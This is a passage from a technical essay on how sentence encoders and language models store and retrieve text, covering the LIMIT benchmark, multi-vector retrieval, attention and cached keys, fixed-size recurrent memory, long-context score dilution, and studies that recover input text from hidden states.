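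The comparison doesn't isolate one cause, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and the encoders also differ in training. It also covers only 46 documents, which take up about 4,600 tokens at roughly 100 tokens each, while the full collection would take up about five million. BM25, a decades-old method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, gets almost everything right, so the task doesn't require much understanding. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and that of the Qwen3 encoder by 39%.

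BM25 succeeds on the original version even though its score is also a dot product, between vectors with one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary, and it also processes documents before any query arrives. So on this task, neither using a single score nor encoding documents in advance is enough to cause failure. The failure must come from the compact vectors that encoders learn to produce.

### Why encoders fail a task that fits in their vectors

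The models fail on the 46 documents even though they have enough dimensions to succeed. The free vectors solved that version with 12 dimensions, and *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 5 are enough for vectors of length 1 if no margin is required. The full version would fit too. LIMIT draws on 1,850 possible likes, so we could give each like its own coordinate and put a 1 there for every person who has it. A query for apples, with a 1 in the apples coordinate and zeros elsewhere, would then score the two right people above everyone else. This takes fewer than half of the 4,096 numbers that Promptriever uses, but it requires knowing the list of likes in advance.

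Weller and colleagues tested whether encoders fail because such lists are unfamiliar. They trained one on similar questions about other likes, and recall@10 rose from near zero to 2.8% at best. Training on the test questions themselves raised it to 99.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar material was not the problem. S and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They split the LIMIT data at random into training and test parts, and training raised recall@10 from about 1% to about 40%. It also lowered the encoder's recall@100 by more than 40% on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web search questions. The two groups used different training sets, which may explain some of the disagreement.

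In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept an encoder's document vectors fixed and computed, for each query, a vector that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. These ideal query vectors achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT. Vectors from actual query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. After training on 70% of LIMIT's queries, a Qwen3 encoder with 4 billion parameters achieved perfect recall on those queries but only 6.8% on the rest, though it had seen all 46 documents in training.

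The 95% ceiling doesn't show that document vectors encode what their texts are about, because computing the ideal query vectors requires the answers. If two documents are relevant, the sum of their vectors will usually work as a query even when the document vectors are random, since random vectors are nearly perpendicular in hundreds of dimensions. The ceiling therefore confirms only that there are enough dimensions. The held-out queries are better evidence of what the vectors encode, and they show that the encoder had memorised pairings without learning how to look up a like.

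Wikum and colleagues also prove that finding a good query encoder can be very hard even when one exists. In their construction, changing one word of a query, such as "insulated" to "lightweight" in a search for a waterproof jacket, can change the correct answers completely. A small network can represent the right mapping, but any learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to beat random guessing. A learner that can use individual examples solves the same task quickly, and Wikum and colleagues call the construction contrived, so the result proves little about ordinary search.

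S and colleagues offer a more tangible explanation for the poor scores on the full dataset. Imagine that every like has a random vector and that a document's vector is the sum of the vectors of its likes. A query for apples matches one term in the sum, while the other terms add noise. The chance that a given irrelevant document beats a relevant one then shrinks roughly as

exp(−c × d / ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of likes per document and c is a constant. Longer lists make mistakes likelier, and so do larger collections, since each additional document is another chance for a false match. Promptriever's scores have this pattern. Its recall@10 is 90.0% among 46 documents and 6.8% among 50,000. But with 48 likes and 4,096 dimensions, the random vectors in this model would hardly ever make a mistake. Trained encoders do much worse than that, presumably in part because they learned to put related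 things close together. S and colleagues mention iced tea and black tea, which a search for one of them can easily confuse. When they switched to dissimilar likes of one token each, though, recall@10 only went from about 1% to about 3%.

Making vectors longer helps only to a degree. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained encoders from two model families with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 numbers. On searches similar to the training data, performance improved with dimension along a power law, with diminishing returns. On less similar tasks, performance was harder to predict, and longer vectors sometimes reduced it. On LIMIT, the effect varies by model. Cutting Promptriever's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 halves its recall@2 on the small version, from 54.3% to 27.0%, while the Qwen3 encoder drops only from 19.0%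 to 16.1%.

### Keeping more vectors, or reading the texts together

One remedy is to skip pooling. ColBERT, the design behind GTE-ModernColBERT, stores a vector for every token of a document and computes

score = sum over query tokens of (largest dot product with any document token)

For the query "who likes apples?", the vector for "apples" needs to match only one token in the list, so the other likes can't dilute the match. After training, a model of this type found 99.8% of the right documents for the held-out LIMIT queries on which the Qwen3 encoder of Wikum and colleagues scored 6.8%. Such models also lost only about 1% on MS MARCO after retraining on LIMIT in the experiments by S and colleagues. This is the search method that comes closest to what a language model keeps, though it stores vectors from only one layer and combines them by a fixed rule.

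A document with m token vectors has more numbers than a document with one vector of the same dimension, so a single vector of the same total length might do as well. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons had not ruled this out. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, settle the question for ranking by constructing queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially long, while sets of vectors need only polynomial size. They turned the construction into a benchmark called ANDOR, on which single-vector encoders did poorly and improved only marginally with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially. ANDOR is better evidence than LIMIT for a limit of the single vector itself, because short vectors that work on LIMIT are known to exist.

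The other remedy is to have one model process the query and the document together, as the rerankers released with the Qwen3 encoders do. Shah and colleagues explain why this cannot replace the first search. The model's output for a document depends on the query, so nothing can be computed in advance, and a collection of N documents requires N passes for every query. Search engines therefore use rerankers only on the best candidates from a method that needs less computation. On the full LIMIT dataset, Promptriever's top 100 results omit 81% of the relevant documents, and a reranker given only those results could not recover them. A chatbot that answers from search results has the same limitation, because it can use only the documents the encoder has found.

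### Cosine similarity

A separate criticism concerns the score itself. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied simple linear models used for recommendations. Training fixes the dot products between user and item vectors, but under one common form of regularization it does not fix the scale of each coordinate. We can multiply a coordinate by 10 in every item vector and divide it by 10 in every user vector, and the model's predictions stay the same.

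Rescaling the coordinates changes the cosines between items. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Stretching the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.98. Two items in the same trained model can therefore look nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite, depending on the scaling.

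Steck and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, training with cosine similarity from the start. Modern sentence encoders largely do this. Weller and colleagues note that nearly all the best encoders use vectors of length 1, and the encoders' training loss depends on the cosines, so stretching a coordinate would change the loss. The criticism therefore applies less strongly to these encoders than to the models it was written about.

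A language model also uses dot products, in attention and to score candidate next tokens, but it does not compute cosines between sentences when it generates text. Researchers compute those cosines from vectors they extract from the model. If the cosines are misleading, the problem is with the measurement, and the model may still use the same vectors effectively.

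## How a language model reads back its context

Suppose a language model has processed the hospital's rule, "Staff must not share a record with a relative unless the patient agrees", and a user then asks, "When may they share it?" The answer is in the last few words of the rule, whose keys and values are still in the cache. To answer, the model only has to attend to those entries.

### Attention step by step

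At the last token of the question, each attention head multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to produce a query q, which it uses to score the stored keys. Slightly simplified from the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues give, the formulas are

wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the width of the head, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. The exponential makes all weights positive and magnifies differences between scores, and the division makes the weights add up to one.

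Let's invent some scores and ignore the question's own tokens. "Unless" and "agrees" score 4, "patient" scores 3, and the other eleven tokens of the rule score 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 54.6, 20.1 and eleven ones, which add up to 140.3, so "unless" gets a weight of 54.6 / 140.3, or 0.389. The question "Who must not share it?" produces a different query, which might give "staff" a score of 4 and "must" and "not" scores of 3. The stored keys and values are the same for both questions.

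| Tokens of the rule | Mean pooling, any question | "When may they share it?" | "Who must not share it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "staff" | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.516 |
| "must", "not" | 0.071 each | 0.007 each | 0.190 each |
| "unless", "agrees" | 0.071 each | 0.389 each | 0.009 each |
| "patient" | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.009 |
| the other eight | 0.071 each | 0.007 each | 0.009 each |

These weights are illustrative. Real heads are less tidy, and many put much of their weight on the first token of the input, whatever it is. The values also contain information about more than their own words, because the hidden state at "agrees" has already taken in information from earlier tokens in the layers below.

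The output of one head is still a blend, like a sentence embedding, but its weights depend on the question. Across its heads and layers, Llama-3.1-8B computes 1,024 such blends for every token it writes. After writing "Only if the", it forms new queries and can put most of the weight on "patient".

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested how far the vector at the final position controls what a model reads. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. They then gave it the same dictionary with a different question, but replaced the output of one block of layers at the final position with the output from the first prompt. In 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt's format, the model answered the first question, which was no longer in the text. Replacing the block's output at the dictionary's positions did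 not have this effect. This is strong evidence that the model selects an entry at the time of the question, at least in a lookup this simple.

### When the question follows the text

The model computes the entries it selects from before it reaches the question. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so none of these entries reflects the question. If the question came first, every token of the rule could attend to it, and the model could store the information relevant to the question.

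A simple way to measure this effect is to give the model the whole prompt twice. Tokens in the second copy can attend to everything in the first, including the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit doesn't come from length alone. In multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, which fits the explanation that the model had encoded the options without any information from the question.

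The largest reported gain was on a list of fifty names followed by "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21.33% of the time after reading the prompt once and 97.33% after reading it twice. Nothing in the list indicates that a name's position will matter, so the model is unlikely to encode it in an easily usable form. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating part of the prompt anyway.

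On ordinary questions, repeating the prompt seems to help only a little. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, though its score on one of them, the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repetition also doubles the size of the cache. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding text gave an average of 68.3%, so most of the benefit came from a small part of the prompt.

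### A test with images

*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures what a single vector loses when an encoder computes it before seeing the question. It tests images, so its figures may not carry over to text. The researchers took seven existing encoders and, for each one, trained a small language model to answer questions about images using the encoder's vector. The language model always saw the question but never the image. The encoder processed only the image in one condition, and the image and question together in the other.

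On 900 test questions, a language model scored between 28.25 and 33.21 when it used vectors that the encoder made without the question. That is only about 6 to 11 points more than the 21.96 scored by a model trained without any vector, which guessed from the question. When the encoder received the question too, the best score was 65.56. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has the image itself in its context, scored 84.30. The table compares the best encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, with Qwen3-VL-2B.

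| Type of image | Vector made before the question | Vector made with the question | Qwen3-VL-2B, with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 62.67 | 81.67 | 81.67 |
| Text in photographs | 23.07 | 59.37 | 85.60 |
| Charts, forms and other documents | 13.88 | 55.64 | 85.63 |
| All | 33.21 | 65.56 | 84.30 |

The vector has 4,096 numbers in both conditions, so its size can't explain why the score nearly doubles. When the encoder has the question, it can fill the vector with the information needed to answer it, or even with the answer itself. With natural images, this was enough to match the model that had the image. With documents, where answers depend on exact words and figures, a gap of 30 points remained.

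The training setup also differed between the two conditions, and Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole setup rather than to the question alone. The question still mattered a great deal, since giving the encoder a wrong one reduced the score from 65.56 to 25.60. The comparison with Qwen3-VL-2B is looser because it is larger than the model that read the vectors and was trained differently. But Qwen3-VL-2B is the closest match in this test to a language model with a document in its context, because it keeps a separate state for each piece of the image.

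### Stored tokens versus a memory of fixed size

A cleaner comparison is possible between models that all predict the next token. Recurrent networks, and newer designs such as Mamba and linear attention, keep a state of fixed size and update it after every token. Linear attention shows most clearly what changes. Without the exponential and the division, the output of a head is

Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = Sᵀq, where S = Σⱼ kⱼvⱼᵀ

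The model can add each token's key and value to the matrix S as it reads, then discard them. For a head of width 128, S has 16,384 numbers whether the text is a sentence or a book. The model still computes the query after reading the text, but now applies it to a sum in which the contributions of different tokens interfere with each other.

In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved a difference between recurrent networks and attention using a task called sparse averaging. Each of N items contains some data and a list of m positions, and for each item the model must output the average of the data at the listed positions. A recurrent network needs a memory of at least roughly N bits, because a list can come after the data and can include any position. A single attention head can do the task with a width that grows with m but only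 logarithmically with N.

For copying a text, the argument is a matter of counting. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, and each of them leads to one output, so a model with such a memory can copy at most 2ᵇ different texts. With D possible tokens there are Dᴸ texts of length L, so for random text

probability of a correct copy ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this and constructed a two-layer transformer that copies very long texts. At each step, it finds where the last few tokens of its output appear in the original text and outputs the token that follows them there. In experiments with an invented phone book, a transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters when the book had at least 70 entries.

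Jelassi and colleagues also trained models to find a given short sequence in a string and output what came after it, placing the sequence either before or after the string. When the sequence came after, fixed-memory models did badly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they handled longer strings perfectly, since they could scan for the sequence and ignore everything else. A sentence encoder in a search system always faces the harder order, because it encodes the text before the query arrives.

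Newer experiments suggest that training often limits recall more than capacity does. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that the number of key-value pairs a linear-attention layer can recall grows in proportion to the size of its state. After training on recall alone, a single layer recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens. Ordinary text provides little such training, because only 1.7% of its tokens complete a rare word pair that has already occurred in the same context.

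The two researchers therefore trained language models of about 340 million parameters on contexts with repeated sentences, and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from distant text. Together, these changes made the models as good at long-distance recall as an attention model with ordinary training, but slightly worse at general language modelling. The counting argument still limits how much the models can recall, but before these changes their recall had been failing well below that limit, much as sentence encoders use only part of the capacity of their vectors.

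Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 use a fixed-size state in most layers and a key-value cache in the rest, so researchers can compare both kinds of memory inside one model. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two such models process a context, deleted one of the two memories and then asked a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up dictionary values and list items when they had only the cache, but got none right when they had only the fixed-size state.

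The fixed-size state preserved something closer to the gist. After a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only this state often said that "sleep" had been on the list, and after "sunflower" and "moonlight" they accepted "sunlight". These mistakes resemble those critics attribute to sentence embeddings. The models also needed this state to follow an instruction to answer in a certain language. With only the cache, they could name the requested language but hardly ever used it.

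Models are never trained with a memory deleted, which may explain part of the collapse. But when Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one context with the state from another, at least 99% of answers took the dictionary value from the cache's context and the language from the state's. A fixed-size state may still be able to support lookup despite the complete failure here, since the linear-attention models of Lindqvist and Orvieto have no other memory. Hybrids apparently learn to use the cache for exact lookup. Their fixed-memory layers still contribute to it, since the block that determined the query in Zeng and colleagues' transplant consisted of such layers.

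A few attention layers may be enough for a model to read back its context. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and Konstas (2026) found that hybrids matched or outperformed pure transformers at retrieving precise information from the context, though transformers remained better at retrieval by position. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that a hybrid can solve a task that neither of its component designs can solve alone. The model must track a series of swaps among pointers and then look up the entry that one of them ends up pointing to.

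The advantage of stored tokens also disappears if a system deletes them too early. Caches take up a lot of memory, so some systems discard entries that look unimportant, often before the question arrives. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) analyzes a cache with many groups of identical entries, where each group answers a different question. A method that chooses entries in advance has to keep something from nearly every group, or it will fail on some question more than a third of the time. If such a method dropped "unless" because nothing had attended to it so far, the model would be much like an encoder that had lost the exception.

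### Narrow heads

An attention head compares vectors by a dot product, as a search engine does, and its vectors have far fewer dimensions than sentence embeddings. So the geometric constraints on which documents a query can rank first also limit which tokens a head can pick out.

Sanford and colleagues derive such a limit from a known result about communication. Alice and Bob each have a private list of m yes-or-no answers and want to find out whether they both said yes to any question. In the worst case, they must exchange at least m bits. The proof encodes Alice's answers in the positions that one item specifies, and Bob's answers in the data at those positions. If an attention head could compute the average accurately, Alice would need to send only her query vector, and Bob could work out the rest. The query must therefore contain at least roughly m bits.

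A query of 128 numbers at 16 bits each has 2,048 bits, so this bound rules out little unless one head must select hundreds or thousands of arbitrary tokens at once. The hospital rule requires selecting only three tokens. A model can also divide a long selection among many heads and layers, or read a few items for each token it writes. Gemini's perfect score on the small LIMIT dataset shows that narrow heads don't prevent a model from finding the right pair among a thousand.

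Narrow heads cause more trouble when the comparison depends on many coordinates. In-context regression requires a model to predict the output for a new input from example pairs of inputs and outputs, so it needs to judge how similar whole input vectors are. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers of various sizes failed at this unless their heads were nearly as wide as the input. But wider heads mean fewer of them if the total width of all heads in a layer is fixed, as *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) assumes.

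Attention is also limited because it compares tokens two at a time. Sanford and colleagues show that one small head can check whether a list contains two numbers that sum to zero, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. For three numbers, a single layer needs more heads, more width or more precision as the list grows. They suspect that deeper models have the same problem but have not proved it. Language probably requires three-way comparisons less often, since a model can first link a verb to its subject and then add the object.

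### Dilution in long contexts

A larger practical problem is that attention weights have to add up to one. Suppose the token that matters scores 4 and all others score 0. Among 14 tokens, it gets a weight of 0.81. Among 10,000, it gets 0.005, although its key and value are still in the cache and it still has the highest score. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. If n competing tokens score within Δ of the right one, its weight w satisfies

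w ≤ 1 / (1 + n × exp(−Δ))

The right token's attention score must exceed every other token's by at least log(9(T − 1)) to guarantee it a weight of at least 0.9 in a context of T tokens. This margin is 4.8 for 14 tokens and 16.0 for a million. It grows slowly with context length, but a model has to learn to produce it.

Most tokens in a long text hardly compete for attention, because their scores are far lower. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measured how much passages that resemble the right one compete with it. By its estimate, if such passages make up 10% of the distracting text in a 128,000-token context, they account for about 97% of the competition. In a hospital's full rulebook, the rules on minors and the police, which may have their own "unless" clauses, would therefore draw more attention away from the right passage than hundreds of pages about parking.

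Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this effect in contexts of up to a million tokens. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. With 500 documents from MS MARCO, it found the right one 95.8% of the time, about as often as a sentence encoder built from the same starting model. With 10,000 documents, it found the right one 0.2% of the time, while the encoder did so 20.2% of the time. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Some individual attention heads still scored that document highest more often than the model output its code, though they also became less reliable.

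Changing the attention formula recovered much of the loss. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the context length n. A lead of Δ then raises the weight by a factor of n^Δ instead of exp(Δ). If Δ is greater than 1, this factor grows faster than the number of competitors. Gollapudi and colleagues scaled scores the same way, but with the number of documents instead of the context length, and also limited some layers to the most promising documents. Accuracy on the 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. On a version of LIMIT with about a million tokens, the modified model ranked the right document first 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the encoder.

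On ordinary search at this scale, a small language model with all the documents in its context did no better than an encoder with one vector per document. It had an advantage only on LIMIT. The test was demanding, because the model had trained on collections of 256 documents and was tested on one about forty times as large. A model with 4 billion parameters and more long-context training reached 16.0% without these changes. That model scores almost perfectly on tests that hide a single odd sentence in a long text, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can find one relevant passage among many similar ones. None of these results measures how often the largest models of late 2026 miss a clause in a long contract.

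Bansal and colleagues tested whether Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters could find a bug hidden in up to 10,000 lines of code, or an error in a bank's transaction log. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding text grew. Letting the models reason at length helped with short contexts but hardly at all with long ones. The researchers then kept the cached keys and values fixed and briefly trained only the matrices that produce queries, using passages from the same text. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on two sets of long-document tasks. The training may have stored a little of the text in those matrices, but since the cache had not changed, it probably already held at least some of the information the model had failed to use.

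## What the last token's state holds

A language model can attend to any token in its context, but whatever it retrieves must pass through a single vector to affect the output. Llama-3.1-8B computes its scores for all 128,000 possible next tokens from the last token's state, which has 4,096 numbers. The sentence embedding of the encoder built from the same model is the same size, so the objection to single vectors seems to apply again at the last step.

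The objection could mean that the model gives two different texts exactly the same state, that it gives them different states from which nobody could recover the texts, or that the states differ by too little to change the next token. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some papers that seem to contradict each other have tested different claims.

### Different texts get different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that exact coincidences have probability zero. Let s be the hospital rule and s′ the version with "staff" and "patient" swapped. If θ stands for all the weights of the model and r(s; θ) for the last-token state it computes for s, the squared distance between the two states is

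h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations in a transformer, such as multiplication, the exponential in attention and the usual activation functions, are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

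It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that makes the two states differ. The texts differ at their first token, so one can set an attention head to attend almost entirely to that position and copy its content. The weights that produce identical states then have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so a model that starts from random weights has zero probability of having them.

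Training for any finite number of steps has zero probability of moving the weights onto this set, because a step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic map. Outside another set of measure zero, it can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into one without volume. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many texts, so the result covers all pairs at once, and the mapping from texts to last-token states is injective with probability one.

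The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models. They computed the last-token states of 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and program code and compared all 5 billion pairs. None of the six models gave two texts the same state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten texts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3-1B, this produced 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. Storing the weights at 4 or 8 bits did not cause collisions either.

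However, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers. At 16 bits per number, a state of 4,096 numbers has fewer possible values than there are possible texts of more than about 3,860 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so some texts must share a state. Nearly all of these texts are random strings that nobody will write, and in the tests the states of ordinary texts were never close to identical.

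Injectivity is also a weaker property than it sounds. Suppose we give every token in the vocabulary a six-digit number, starting from 000001, and write the numbers of a text one after another behind a decimal point. Different texts then get different decimals, so a single coordinate can represent every text injectively. But replacing the hundredth token changes only decimal places 595 to 600, a difference too small for any practical system to detect.

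### Recovering the text from the states of all its tokens

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which reconstructs a text from its hidden states at one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then repeats the search at each later position, keeping the tokens it has already found. A text of T tokens takes at most T × V attempts, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and usually far fewer because the algorithm uses gradients to find likely candidates. SIPIT recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds per text on average. With a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 texts of 10 tokens each after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

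In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search for the same problem on GPT-2 Small. For each position, they adjusted an artificial input embedding by gradient descent until the model produced roughly the target state, then looked for a nearby real token that reproduced the target. This recovered 66.9% of 10-token texts exactly. With more steps and 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000, they recovered 97.5%.

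Most of the errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their input embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits are easier to identify. SIPIT recovered all of the texts on which Słowikowski and Majewski compared the two methods, so the errors come from the search and not from missing information. SIPIT was also at least 27 times as fast.

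Both methods need the hidden states of all positions. At each position, they already know every earlier token, so they have to identify only one more from its state. This is much easier than recovering a whole text from the final state. For 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, SIPIT needs at most about 2 million attempts, while trying every possible text without the intermediate states would take about 5 × 10⁸¹. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, and leave an efficient method to future work.

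### Recovering the text from the last state alone

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a language model, took its last-token state for a text and trained a second model, the decoder, to reproduce the whole text from that one vector. The table gives the share of tokens the decoder got right on ordinary web text.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
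|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| BERT-large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

To test how much this depends on training, Badger also trained small eight-layer models for different purposes and tested them on texts of 512 tokens. Some were transformers with states of 512 numbers, and the others were masked mixers with states of 1,024 numbers. Masked mixers replace attention with fixed learned weights between positions. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input into a vector and reproduce the input from that vector.

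| What the model was trained to do | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Predict the next token | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Predict the next token, then match queries with documents | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Reproduce its input (autoencoder) | 33.5% | 77.0% |

Models trained for next-token prediction scored barely higher than untrained ones. The two untrained designs differ in size but both scored 4.7%, which suggests that a decoder gets roughly this score by guessing common tokens and ignoring the vector. Subtracting this rate from the scores of Llama and Qwen3 leaves about three to five tokens recovered beyond guessing, whether the text had 16 tokens or 512. The subtraction is approximate because these models split text into tokens differently. Still, the result fits the idea that the last state contains a few tokens in an easily readable form, perhaps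 the most recent ones, though the scores don't show which.

The autoencoders store far more in vectors of the same width, so size is not the obstacle. On 256 tokens, they reached 95.4% accuracy with a transformer and 99.6% with a mixer, whereas Kuratov and colleagues gave about ten tokens as typical for encoders. Training for search removed this ability, or at least made it undetectable. When Badger retrained a mixer autoencoder to match queries with documents, the decoder's accuracy on 512 tokens fell to 5.5%. By this measure, a vector trained for search records the text no better than the last-token state of an ordinary language model.

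These recovery rates are lower limits, because the decoders were usually no larger than the models whose states they decoded and were trained for at most about 24 hours on an H100 GPU. To test the method, Badger froze autoencoders whose own decoders recovered 43.3% and 91.8% of tokens, then trained new decoders for them, which recovered 33.5% and 77.0% respectively. The method therefore misses some information known to be there. It may miss more in a language model's state, which was never trained to suit such a decoder.

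A better attack might recover considerably more. Vec2Text recovered most 32-token passages exactly from a search encoder's vectors, but it could revise its guesses many times, while Badger's decoder has only one attempt. Recovery also varied with the type of text. From BERT-large, the decoder recovered 72.3% of tokens in 16-token mathematical texts and 40.2% in general web text, presumably because mathematical writing is more predictable.

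None of this contradicts the injectivity theorem. Badger expects practically every model to give distinct outputs to the texts of a finite collection, but counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the reverse mapping with a feasible amount of computation. The six-digit decimals meet the theorem's condition, but they fail Badger's if a reader can make out only their first few digits. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a method fails to recover the input, the cause is not missing information. That holds for exact arithmetic, but it does not establish whether a decoder, or the model itself, can use the information.

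### What next-token training puts in the last state

A language model gains little by storing the whole text in its last-token state. Badger points out that predicting a token usually depends on only a few of the earlier ones. The others stay in the cache, so the model can attend to them later. For example, once the model has written "Only if the", its last-token state has to favour "patient" over other words, but it doesn't need to contain the exact wording of the ban on sharing records.

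Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe next-token training as a form of contrastive training in which tokens take the place of documents. Each training step pulls the state towards the output vector of the token that came next and pushes it away from those of other tokens. This is why their two example sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, can have similar states just before the word "done".

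To see which internal vectors capture a text's meaning, one study used various vectors from unmodified language models as sentence embeddings on 14 tasks, such as search and clustering. For some of the vectors, it added a prompt asking for the text's meaning in one word, like the prompt in *ReverseEOL*, which gathers the meaning at the last position. Adding this prompt affected the average scores considerably.

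| Vector used as the sentence embedding | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token state | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Last-token state, with the one-word prompt | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| Average of hidden states over all tokens | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Average of attention values over all tokens | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Attention values, weighted by the last token's attention | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| The same weighting, with the one-word prompt | 52.0 | 45.0 |

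The averages in the table use selected layers. Attention values did much better than hidden states even when the method averaged both over all tokens, and in Qwen3 the values have only a quarter as many numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that values better represent a token's influence on the continuation of the text, which they treat as a stand-in for its meaning. They tested this by cutting long documents in two and matching the halves by their embeddings. In the deeper layers, matching by values identified the correct half more often than matching by hidden states.

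The score for the weighted values fell by about 20 points when the last token's ordinary attention determined the weights, but most or all of that loss disappeared when the model was about to name the sentence's meaning. What the model gathers at the last token therefore depends on what it is about to write, so a poor score for the last-token state under one prompt doesn't show that the model has lost the meaning.

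These benchmarks measure both what a vector contains and how easily it can be compared with other vectors, often by cosine. The average of hidden states scores only 33, although it draws on every token. A later layer of the same model does not have to compare vectors by cosine, so it may be able to use information that these tests miss.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene and recorded the states of the first 128 tokens it generated. They then measured whether captions with similar states belonged to images that a vision model also treats as similar. The average over all generated tokens matched the vision model's similarities more closely than the state of any single token did, including the last.

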